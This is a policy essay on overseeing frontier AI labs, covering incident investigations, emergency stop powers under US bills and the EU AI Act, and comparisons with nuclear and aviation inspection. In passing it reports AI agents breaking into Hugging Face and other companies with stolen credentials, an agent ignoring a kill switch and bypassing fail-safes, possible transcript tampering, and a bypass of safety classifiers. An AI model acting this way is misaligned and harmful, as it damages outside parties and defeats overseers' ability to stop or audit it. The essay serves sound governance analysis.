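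The seven days would begin only when a developer discovered the activity. Freedman and Hadfield point out that Anthropic's models had broken into three outside companies months before Anthropic noticed. It found the intrusions when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's announcement. A reporting duty alone gives a lab little reason to look hard for such activity, since it needn't report what it doesn't find. The duty would work better if somebody also checked the lab's monitoring.

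Markey's bill offers the strongest access to evidence and the clearest promise of a public report. Its voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses could also help, because pilots have long reported their own mistakes under a similar scheme. It is not entirely clear which systems the bill covers. ExecutiveGov says it covers non-federal systems, "particularly" those that support critical infrastructure, whereas SC Media mentions only federal systems and critical infrastructure. Under the narrower description, an attack on a company that hosts AI models might not qualify.

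The ROOT CAUSE Act has a sponsor from each party, which would help a board survive a change of government. Its weakness is that it puts the board inside CISA, which advises companies and agencies on defending their systems, so CISA's own advice might be part of what went wrong. Congress took the NTSB out of the transport department to avoid this kind of conflict. The Cyber Safety Review Board also sat inside Homeland Security, where one administration could dismiss all its members at once. Requiring a majority vote to investigate lets the board concentrate on important cases, but a reluctant majority could also use it to avoid an embarrassing one.

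Combining the three would make more sense than using any one alone. Mandatory reports would go to a board that has subpoena power and is outside the agencies it may have to criticise. Like the FRONTIER Act, all three bills will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass them.

### What an AI investigation would have to find

A board that specialised in cyber-attacks would ask how the attackers got in, but when the attacker is an AI agent, investigators also need to know why it tried. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants labs to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. Investigators would look for the "motives" behind an agent's conduct and trace them to its training and the conditions it worked in. METR would prefer independent researchers to carry out these investigations, or at least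 to review the lab's own.

The July inquiry could answer only part of that, because it described how the agents reasoned but couldn't examine their training. METR's plan would need much deeper access, possibly for weeks or months. Labs regard their training methods as some of their most valuable secrets, and few would voluntarily give an outsider that much access, which is an argument for giving a public board the power to require it.

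The evidence also has to exist when investigators arrive. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan propose that developers keep records and provide them on request, including logs of an agent's activity, documentation of the system and information about the tools the agent used. They sort the causes of incidents into features of the system, such as its training data; the context, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a web page; and errors in the agent's reasoning, such as misunderstanding a request.

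The scheme would make incidents easier to compare, and a duty to keep records costs far less than a standing board. But logs can contain customers' private conversations, so requiring labs to keep everything would put privacy at risk. A reasonable compromise might be for labs to delete ordinary logs after a short period, but to preserve the logs and a working copy of the model as soon as they suspect a serious incident.

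### Can a public report stand in for public participation?

Members of the public don't sit on the NTSB or vote on its findings, and few people seem to mind, perhaps because they can read its reports. A good report helps voters blame the right people, gives journalists something to check and shows legislators which rule failed. Lau and colleagues report that in an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. People who vote partly on AI need reliable facts about it, and a 91-page account from outsiders is more useful to them than a press release.

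A report can replace public participation fairly well in establishing what happened. For example, three competent people who had read some of the agents' transcripts would judge whether the agents had tampered with them better than a thousand citizens voting on the question.

This arrangement works much less well for choosing the questions. A citizens' panel might have asked OpenAI straight away whether anything similar had happened before, and whether the company had learned enough to prevent it from happening again. The August report shows that the investigators were not free to answer those questions. Publishing the proposed scope for a week and letting anyone suggest additions would be an easy remedy. The investigators could reject suggestions but would have to give reasons.

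Someone must also decide what to do about a report's findings. The NTSB can leave that to a regulator with established powers and a duty to reply. Frontier AI has no comparable regulator, so an excellent report might lead only to another promise from the lab. Even in aviation, the public probably trusts reports in large part because somebody usually acts on them.

### Victims and the courts

People harmed by an incident have a stronger claim to be heard than other members of the public, because they know things the investigators need and have to live with the result. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Jordan v United Kingdom* (2001) that an investigation into a killing by state agents must involve the victim's family as far as necessary to protect their legitimate interests. After an air disaster in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board has to brief families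 before it briefs the public, although the families can't join the investigation as parties.

Hugging Face, the most obvious victim in July, could defend its interests by publishing its own timeline. Other victims may not have been able to do the same. The agents used stolen credentials that belonged to Hugging Face account holders. The inquiry did not cover whether the agents had used the same channels to attack anyone else, and Wijk and colleagues left out some details because those details named outside services that nobody had publicly linked to the incident. This may have spared those services unfair suspicion, but a company that didn't know the agents had attacked it couldn't find out from the report. Investigators should therefore at least have a duty to notify victims privately.

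Victims may also want compensation, and some critics fear that an inquiry that doesn't assign blame would make it harder to get. The lab holds nearly all the evidence, and if the best experts spend a year explaining a failure but a court can't consider their explanation, the victims have to pay for a second investigation, probably a worse one. This would hurt victims of AI incidents more than victims of air crashes, because aviation has well-developed law and many independent engineers who can testify.

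A public inquiry can also hinder prosecutions. The inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017, obtained a promise from the Attorney General that witnesses' oral evidence would not be used to prosecute them. When the inquiry published its final report seven years after the fire, the police had charged nobody over the deaths. The case was extremely complicated, so the inquiry may not have been the main cause of the delay.

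The NTSB's rule is narrower than the objection suggests. It keeps the board's report and its opinion on probable cause out of damages cases, but courts can admit its investigators' factual reports. Victims can also demand documents from the company and question its staff under oath. The ROOT CAUSE Act's reviews would not assign liability, but that alone would not stop a court from using their findings.

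Liability also gives the public a small role, because a damages claim can go to trial before a jury. No other route described here lets members of the public decide something themselves. A law that kept too much evidence from juries would reduce that role to make investigators' work easier. Congress could protect what employees tell a board in interviews, and the board's opinion on the cause, while requiring the lab to give its logs to victims who sue.

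## Who may order a lab to stop, and under what limits?

An investigation can take months because the harm has already happened. An official who believes a model is about to cause harm may have only hours to act, with incomplete evidence and no time to consult the people the decision will affect. Members of Congress have proposed several laws to give officials that power, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department acted without such a law.

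### Why a stop needs more justification than an inspection

If a court rules an inspection unlawful, the inspectors can return the documents, and although some secrets may have leaked, the lab has kept its business running. But a stop order takes effect at once, and if a court overturns it a month later, the lab has still lost that month. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, former White House adviser Dean Ball explains that labs recover much of a model's enormous cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink.

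Users also lose when a lab is ordered to stop, and nobody consults them first. Mythos 5, one of the two models Anthropic withdrew in June, was available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Perez. The withdrawal took a tool away from people who were protecting others against attacks.

Inspecting a lab and ordering it to stop also require different evidence. A reasonable suspicion is enough for an inspection, because the inspector is trying to find out whether there is a danger. An official who orders a stop claims to know already that there is one. If the evidence is secret, neither the lab nor its users can show that it is wrong.

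Waiting to hear a lab's objections can also lead to irreversible harm, and the victims of an attack have no chance to object either. An official may therefore be right to stop a model first and hear objections later. But anyone with that power should face tighter limits than an inspector does.

### What emergency powers usually require

In the Roman Republic, a consul could name a dictator to deal with a particular crisis, usually at the Senate's request. The dictator had to step down within six months. By custom the consul named somebody else, so he had less reason to invent an emergency. In *The Law of the Exception* (2004), John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino treat this separation between declaring an emergency and holding emergency powers as a central feature of the Roman model.

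Modern emergency laws often fix the trigger in advance. American stock exchanges stop trading for fifteen minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that exchanges set such levels in calm periods so that nobody has to choose one in a panic. AI has no equivalent of a share index, so a law on dangerous models has to use words such as "imminent", which somebody must interpret.

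Proportionality means choosing the mildest measure that will deal with the danger. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets states suspend some rights in an emergency, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. For a model, this might mean blocking one capability or a group of suspicious accounts before taking the whole system offline.

A time limit forces officials to reconsider once they know more, though it does little good if they can renew their own powers. Under the US National Emergencies Act, the president can extend an emergency each year by publishing a notice. Presidents have done so with the emergency over Iran since 1979. Bruce Ackerman proposed a stronger limit in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). A government could act alone for a week or two. It would then need a majority in the legislature to continue, and a larger majority every two months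 after that, rising to 80 per cent.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration can suspend an airline's certificate immediately if it finds an emergency, but the airline can have a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, review that finding. The airline has 48 hours to request the review, and the board must answer within five days. The aircraft stay on the ground in the meantime.

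Courts can also rule quickly. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later, because no statute gave him that power. After ordering a lab to stop, officials should tell the public what danger they feared and whether it proved real.

Some scholars think these safeguards ask too much. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that judges and legislators should mostly defer to the executive in an emergency, because the executive knows more and acts faster. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, held that no constitution can list every emergency in advance.

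Schmitt was right that a law cannot list every danger in advance, but it can still specify who decides, for how long, and who reviews the decision. Posner and Vermeule's argument depends on the executive knowing more than anyone else, which is doubtful for frontier AI. Ball wrote in June that senior officials had recently dismissed the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within days of hiring him. The rest of the staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis.

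### The suspension of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It was the same model as Mythos 5, with added classifiers that sent questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Somebody then demonstrated a way around the classifiers. The directive of 12 June barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from both models. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down, according to an Axios report that Perez cites.

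The legal basis for the unpublished directive is still uncertain. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, calls it an "Is-Informed Letter", a notice that one company needs an export licence for a product that others might sell without one. That would explain why the directive covered Anthropic's employees, since American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But Mills's article is weak evidence of what the directive contained.

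If the letter did rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Anthropic would have had little chance in court. That statute exempts export decisions from the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies, leaving mainly constitutional claims and the argument that officials exceeded their powers. Four days before the directive, *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticised the president's new executive order on AI for relying on broad executive discretion and trying to avoid accountability to the courts.

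Sources give the suspension's length as either 18 or 19 days because they count to different events. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and that Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Perez adds that Anthropic restored access in stages, after training a new classifier to block the demonstrated bypass.

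The government had a serious case. Anthropic itself had judged the unprotected model too dangerous for general release, and the classifiers were the main barrier between the public and the model's most dangerous abilities. Once someone had shown a way through, every day the model stayed online gave attackers another chance to find it. Few businesses could have come to depend on Fable in three days, so stopping it then was less disruptive than stopping it in September would have been. The restriction also ended soon after Anthropic fixed the fault, which suggests that the fault was at least part of the reason for the restriction.

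Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The second point is the strongest, because withdrawing Fable added very little security if an attacker could get the same help from a competitor's product. But Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the danger, and the government published nothing that would let an outsider compare the models.

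The order was also poorly matched to the danger. A bypass helps American hackers as much as foreign ones, yet American hackers would have kept their access if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality. An order to take Fable offline until the classifier worked would have been simpler and would have let the defenders keep using Mythos.

Ball's main objection is that the government had created a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, including the government. Without a standard, he argued, officials would refuse every request to release a powerful model. His prediction was too strong, because Fable was back within days and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July. Ball now works at OpenAI, whose model the government had also delayed, though he says the essay doesn't give the company's view. He accepts that the government acted on serious security concerns.

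The secrecy also meant that outsiders could not tell whether the June directive was a safety measure or a punishment. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that the administration had banned Anthropic from Pentagon contracts in February. Nothing public shows that the directive was retaliation, but an honest government would have gained from publishing its reasons.

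A short restriction on Fable was probably defensible given what the government knew, but the way the government imposed it was not, because it followed almost none of the usual safeguards. There was no trigger fixed in advance, no published time limit and no separate body to check the claim of urgency. The government has also not said publicly whether the danger proved real. Only the staged return is worth copying, because it tied each step to evidence that the problem was under control.

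### How the European Commission could withdraw a model

The EU's procedure is slower and much clearer. Under the AI Act, the Commission can restrict a general-purpose model in these steps:

1. The AI Office learns of a possible danger, perhaps from its scientific panel or from a company that builds on the model.
2. It requests documents and information (Article 91). The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for a misleading answer.
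3. If the documents aren't enough, or if it suspects a risk across the EU, the Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of national representatives (Article 92). It can demand technical access, including to source code.
4. It may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers adequate commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.
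5. Otherwise the Commission can request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).
6. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

The Commission's request is effectively a demand, because a fine of that size backs it. Article 94 therefore gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the provider how to challenge it. The provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the measure takes effect. In an urgent case the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review its decision.

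The provider can ask the EU's General Court to annul the measure within two months. The measure stays in force during the case unless a judge grants interim relief, which requires the provider to show serious and irreparable harm. EU judges don't usually count lost money as irreparable, so a provider might win its case long after the model had become obsolete. Users would find it even harder to challenge the measure, because they generally have to show that it affects them individually.

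The EU handles authorisation and public reasons much better than the June directive does, but its procedure has gaps. Article 93 sets no expiry date, so a restriction could outlast the danger. It requires a "serious and substantiated concern" from an evaluation for risk-reduction measures, but withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission investigates, decides and fines, so the court is the only separate check. The powers of restriction, withdrawal and recall apply to the European market, so the Commission couldn't use them to halt a training run in California.

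### Five American proposals

None of the American proposals is law. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act are House bills from July 2026. Senator Ed Markey's bill would create an AI safety board. The AEGIS Act is a private draft that Anthropic has circulated in Congress. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act began in November as an outline from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer and was a discussion draft by 4 December.

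The table gives the emergency provisions as the sponsors, the press and law firms describe them. A dash means that they give no rule.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Court's role | Duration | Lab's appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July text) | Present or impending risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | Secretary of Commerce | Reviews afterwards | 45 days, then 90, renewable on a fresh finding | Expedited hearing, then federal court |
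| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Secretary of Homeland Security | Reviews afterwards | – | Reconsideration, then federal appeals court |
| AEGIS Act (Anthropic's draft) | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Decides before any order | – | – |
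| SAFE AI Act (outline, then discussion draft) | "Serious and immediate danger" | Secretary of Commerce | – | – | – |
| AI safety board (Markey's Senate bill) | No stop order; the board investigates | – | – | – | – |

The FRONTIER Act has the most complete set of safeguards. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem if time allowed. A final order would need a written finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for ending it, and Congress would receive a copy. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order, so the lab wouldn't have to prove its model was safe.

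Its time limits are looser than they look. If a final order immediately followed a provisional one, a model could be offline for 135 days before the Secretary needed a fresh finding. That could cover most of the months in which a lab recoups its investment. The Secretary, who issued the first order, would also decide whether to renew it, as presidents do with national emergencies. A judge or a congressional committee would be a better choice to make that decision.

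The Kill Switch Act does more to keep orders proportionate. Anadolu Agency reports that officials could order a lab to reduce computing power, disable one capability or limit access before ordering a full shutdown. The lab would have to notify affected users where possible. It would also have to preserve the model and its records, which would help any later investigation. A request for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Defying an order could cost a lab $20 million a day, twice the maximum penalty in the FRONTIER Act.

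The bill might not have applied to the breach at Hugging Face, the incident that made the bill topical. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that a covered incident must take place outside structured testing, and that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties. The breach began inside a test, mostly with an unreleased model.

Anthropic's draft bill separates the powers most cleanly, since the department that sees the danger can't itself order a lab to stop. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Only the Commerce Department could then act, by asking a federal judge in Washington for an order. This needn't be slow, since a judge can rule within hours if the evidence is ready. But the judge would depend heavily on experts from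 the two sides, the department and the lab.

Anthropic has a clear interest here, since its draft would have made the June directive unlawful and barred every other federal agency from suspending a model. The draft's threshold is also very high. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading labs have disclosed has come near $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak. Having a single lawful route is still a good goal, and the FRONTIER Act shares it. The Act's emergency section would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A government could try to avoid that section by claiming a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreigners.

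*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "due process" but doesn't specify its form. Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Secretary would gain the emergency power almost immediately, while most of the SAFE AI Act's other measures would wait 18 months. That order makes sense for safety, but it also means that officials would be able to stop models more than a year before most of the new standards existed. Ball complained about this in June.

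Hashim and colleagues also describe Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Under such a licensing system, the lab has to show that the danger is low enough, rather than the government having to find a danger as it does under a stop order. Because the model would stay off the market if officials did nothing, a licensing system needs deadlines for officials even more than a stop power does.

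Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reports that another group of senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were discussing a power to block unsafe models, and that companies could challenge a block in federal court. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that President Trump said in September that existing authorities were adequate, which suggests he wouldn't sign a bill with new rules. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate if everyone voted, and Lau and colleagues give Democrats 56 seats in the next Senate.

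California might act sooner. In November the governor's administration proposed letting state officials halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of loss of control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the lab could seek a temporary injunction, that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure, and that the Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every order. The legislature hasn't enacted the proposal. Investigating every order is a good idea because it would cover orders that turned out to be mistakes.

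### An incident that costs $300 million

A hypothetical incident shows how much the triggers matter. A large lab sells AI agents that companies use to manage payments. Without instructions from anyone, the agents break into several banks' systems and destroy equipment and records, causing $300 million in damage but no deaths. The lab repairs the fault and estimates a 5 per cent chance of another such attack in the next month, while government testers estimate 25 per cent.

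| Proposal | Could it support a stop order? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Only if the next attack could be much worse | The risk must reach $1 billion in property damage or 50 casualties |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | The damage has already passed $100 million |
| AEGIS Act | Probably not | A judge would have to find an imminent risk above $1 billion or 50 casualties |
| SAFE AI Act | Perhaps | The danger is serious, but the two sides dispute whether it is immediate |
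| AI safety board | No | The board could only investigate |

Suppose that a month's suspension would cost the lab and its customers $40 million, and that another attack would do $300 million in damage. The expected loss from leaving the agent running is then $15 million by the lab's estimate and $75 million by the testers'. The suspension is worth its cost if the probability of another attack is above about 13 per cent, so it is justified on the testers' estimate but not on the lab's.

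The Kill Switch Act would allow an order in either case, because its trigger is damage that has already occurred. That makes it easy to apply, but officials could invoke it after the danger had passed. The proportionality requirement would then have to be the main limit on what they could order. At 5 per cent, officials might reasonably restrict the agent's access to banks and leave the rest of the service alone.

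The FRONTIER Act rightly bases orders on future risk, but this requires a forecast. If one repeat in ten would exceed $1 billion, the testers' estimate implies a 2.5 per cent chance of such an attack within the month, and the lab's implies 0.5 per cent. The bill covers a "foreseeable, material" risk but sets no minimum probability. The Secretary could probably defend a 45-day order at 2.5 per cent, but the lab's lawyer could argue just as confidently that this was too low to be material.

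Using both past damage and future risk as triggers would be better than using either alone. Past damage above $100 million could permit a short stop order while experts examined the cause, and only a finding about future risk could extend it. Officials wouldn't have to wait for a billion-dollar disaster, and a lab that had fixed the fault would soon resume work.

### Can anyone carry out the order?

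All of this assumes that the lab can obey an order to stop. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in* reports that one OpenAI agent did not respond to a "kill switch" and bypassed several fail-safes before somebody stopped it manually.

Perez argues that the image of a switch misleads lawmakers. His example is an escalator at a station near Boston, where a man lay trapped by his clothing in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The button worked and everyone present was entitled to use it, so a power to stop something may still fail because nobody uses it.

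The problem is harder for AI agents because the developer, the cloud company and the customer may each control part of the system, so stopping it in one place can leave it running in another. Perez wants the law to specify who may interrupt what, on what evidence and on whose knowledge, and when operation may resume. None of the forty instruments he surveyed fully covers when operation may resume.

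He tested his theory on about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, which two language models coded independently. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he kept. This figure probably overstates the failure rate, because stopping a system before it causes harm seldom leaves an incident to record. The two models could also have made the same coding mistakes.

Perez's breakdown of the causes is more useful, though it complicates his argument. The gaps were mostly legal or institutional for economic and informational harms, but mostly technical for physical harms and for agents. A new emergency power would therefore help least with the systems that worry him most, unless labs also had to build in ways to stop them. He accepts this, and his first proposal is a duty to maintain that ability wherever someone could halt an agent.

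He would also let officials order infrastructure providers to interrupt a system, for instance by telling a cloud company to cut it off. This may be the only remedy if a model has escaped its developer's control. It would also affect companies that had done nothing wrong and customers who had never used the model, so it needs stricter conditions than an order to the lab.

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who inside an organisation can say no, who outside it can, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. A proper answer must include a named person, a date, a number, and a stop mechanism that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. They propose that labs first publish their answers. Contracts would then give an outside supervisor the power to stop a system, and laws would follow.

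The demand for a named official is a good test of the June directive, since someone who has to sign and defend an order is less likely to issue it carelessly. The proposal for a contract is also promising, because a lab can agree to give up its own freedom to release a model, even though it can't consent to danger on its neighbours' behalf. A private supervisor that can only stop a lab therefore needs less public authority than one whose approval would expose people to a risk.

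Their historical argument is less convincing. They examined fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to missile inspections, and found that nearly all began when one party adopted one rule without waiting for the rest. But a list of mechanisms that survived can't show how many small beginnings failed. They also acknowledge that publication leaves the lab free to carry on, so it would be little help in the hours when somebody needs to stop a model.

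Testing is the part of the proposal that legislators could adopt most easily. A lab and the responsible officials could rehearse a suspension once a year, with outside observers timing it and noting which customers lost a service they couldn't replace. In June, a rehearsal would have shown before any emergency that Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality.

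## How does overseeing a private lab differ from overseeing a state?

A government can order a lab to stop because the lab does business on its territory, but nobody has the same power over a government. Nuclear inspectors can enter most countries only because those countries agreed to it by treaty. People who want an international AI agency often use nuclear inspection as their model, but the comparison is useful mainly for showing how labs differ from states. A lab has to obey the law whether or not it has agreed to, but it can defend itself in court with rights that a state under inspection doesn't have.

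| | State under nuclear safeguards | Private lab in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the overseer's right | A treaty and an agreement that the state has accepted | Laws that bind the company without its consent |
| Rights it can invoke | Sovereignty and the limits in its agreement | Protection from unreasonable searches, trade secrets, free speech, due process |
| Whom it already answers to | Its voters, if elections are free, and other governments | Directors, shareholders, customers, regulators and courts |
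| Sanctions | Public reports, trade restrictions, Security Council measures | Fines, lost contracts, stop orders, prosecution |
| Withdrawal | Three months' notice | It can leave a market, but must obey the law while it operates there |

### Nuclear inspection by consent

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Its right to do so comes mostly from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to build any and to sign agreements letting the IAEA verify this. Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the records with what they find, take measurements, seal containers and install cameras. The treaty's five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) don't have to open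 all their material to inspection, though each has volunteered some civilian sites.

Inspectors who want deeper access to a state need its fresh consent, much as a private evaluator does when negotiating with a lab. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site they already visited. The existing agreements let them verify what Iraq declared but gave them few ways to find what it hid. In 1997 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) approved a model "additional protocol", which states can choose to adopt. A state that does so must declare more of its nuclear industry and let inspectors visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples. Roughly 140 states have brought a protocol into force, but Iran, which had applied its protocol provisionally since 2016, stopped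 in 2021.

If the board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it can report the state to the UN Security Council. In 2006 the Council imposed sanctions on Iran after such a report. In 2011 the board reported Syria, over the objections of Russia and China, and the Council did nothing. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, note that these referrals are slow, set the great powers against one another, and have sometimes ended in military action.

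A state can leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by giving three months' notice and explaining which extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. A lab cannot withdraw from a law such as California's SB 53, which requires it to report incidents to the state. It could keep a product out of a market, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some of its models from the European Union, but it would lose the customers there.

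A government's consent to a treaty justifies inspections less than it seems to, because the public may have had no say. North Koreans, for example, had none when their government joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. Joining meant that the government couldn't object to inspectors, but it is hard to see how it showed that the public had authorised them. Where a parliament has debated and ratified the treaty, inspectors have a much better claim to act with the public's authority.

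### Auditing the regulator instead of the airline

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, audits states rather than airlines. Its auditors examine whether each state has the laws, staff and procedures to oversee its own airlines, and ICAO publishes how well the state complies with international standards.

ICAO doesn't punish states that do badly, but other countries can act on what it finds. As Trager and colleagues explain, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if it judges that the country's oversight doesn't meet ICAO standards. In 2021 the FAA downgraded Mexico, and for more than two years Mexican airlines couldn't add routes to the United States. The FAA was judging Mexico's aviation authority, so even careful Mexican airlines lost business, which gave the whole industry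 a reason to want a better regulator.

No country has to surrender its sovereignty for this to work. Mexico can run its aviation authority as it likes, and the United States can decide whose aircraft may land. Similarly, ports can detain ships from countries that fail to meet international standards. These sanctions are also much easier to use than a Security Council resolution, because one country can apply them alone. In 2015, for example, Britain stopped flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el Sheikh after an airliner from there crashed in the Sinai.

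### What a company can refuse

A legislature can regulate a business on its territory without the business's consent, but American courts limit how officials may inspect one. In 1975 a federal safety inspector arrived at Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. He had received no complaint; his agency's selection process had picked the firm. The owner asked for a warrant and turned him away. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court ruled for the owner by five votes to three.

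The Court made the warrant fairly easy to get. An agency can get one by showing that it chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, even if it has no evidence that the business has broken the law. A warrant requirement would therefore hardly hinder an agency that inspected every large lab once a year, but it would hinder an official who singled out one lab because its chief executive had annoyed the president.

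Some industries don't get even this protection. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a warrantless police search of a Brooklyn junkyard because the state closely regulated car dismantling. Such inspections must serve a substantial government interest and be necessary to the regulatory scheme. The statute must also substitute for a warrant by making clear to owners what to expect and limiting the inspectors' discretion.

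The Supreme Court sometimes allows warrantless inspections of closely regulated industries, but it has kept that category small. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it counted only four in its past decisions: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a junkyard. It refused to add hotels, which cities have licensed for centuries. New York's registration of labs and Illinois's audits are too recent to make frontier AI a strong fifth case, so a legislature that wants surprise inspections would be wise to provide for warrants.

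A company has much less power than a state to withhold documents. Unlike an individual, it can't refuse to produce them because they would incriminate it. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the US Supreme Court held that an agency may demand a company's records just to check that the company is obeying the law, provided the demand is within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant. An IAEA inspector can't ask a government for all its relevant files on those terms.

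Trade secret protection limits what officials can do with a lab's information more than it limits their ability to obtain it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the US Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property. The government might owe compensation if it published secrets it had promised to protect, but not if the company had submitted them knowing that the law allowed disclosure. Legislators can avoid most such claims by stating at the start which findings an AI overseer will publish.

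Free speech is a less predictable defence. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. The judges thought this forced the companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. A lab might make the same argument against having to publish its opinion of how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe, but it would have a weaker case against having to report how many tests it had run.

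### Does a company deserve less protection than a country?

One argument for strong oversight is that a company has no sovereignty. Sovereignty deserves respect largely because it lets a people govern itself, and a company does not serve that purpose. A company exists because a legislature allows investors to form it and limits their liability for its debts. On this view, overseeing a lab needs less justification than overseeing a state.

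A government can pass a law about AI without Anthropic's agreement, whereas inspecting a country without its agreement might require an army. That doesn't mean overseers of companies need fewer limits. A government can expel nuclear inspectors it dislikes, but a lab that its own government treats unfairly can only appeal to the courts and public opinion. If Pettit is right that uncontrolled power makes people unfree, an overseer needs to be more tightly controlled when the party it oversees is weaker.

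Others argue that a lab needs more external control than a government does, because it has comparable power but the people it affects cannot vote its managers out. A large lab sets the rules for what hundreds of millions of people can do with its models, and it can change those rules overnight.

This exaggerates a lab's power in one respect. A lab can't tax, imprison or conscript anyone, and a dissatisfied customer can usually switch to a competitor. But switching doesn't help people who were never customers. Hugging Face, for example, hadn't agreed to let OpenAI's agents into its systems, and could not have prevented the attack by switching to another lab. The case for external control is therefore strongest where a lab's decisions endanger outsiders, and much weaker where they concern prices or a chatbot's tone.

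A lab's lack of voters also does not settle who should control it. Giving the government a say over every release would add a powerful technology to the police and army it already controls. Letting the lab create its own democratic institutions would avoid that, but it runs into a problem of authority. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* (2022), the political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal accept that technology companies can strengthen values associated with democracy, such as transparency and accountability, but deny that the companies currently have the right kind of authority to make global AI governance democratic.

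That seems correct. If OpenAI let its users vote on a safety policy, the company would still have decided who could vote, what they could vote on and whether to obey the result. In another 2022 article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, Erman and Furendal argue that good outcomes aren't enough for legitimacy, which requires at least a democratic minimum. They conclude that much existing global AI governance falls short.

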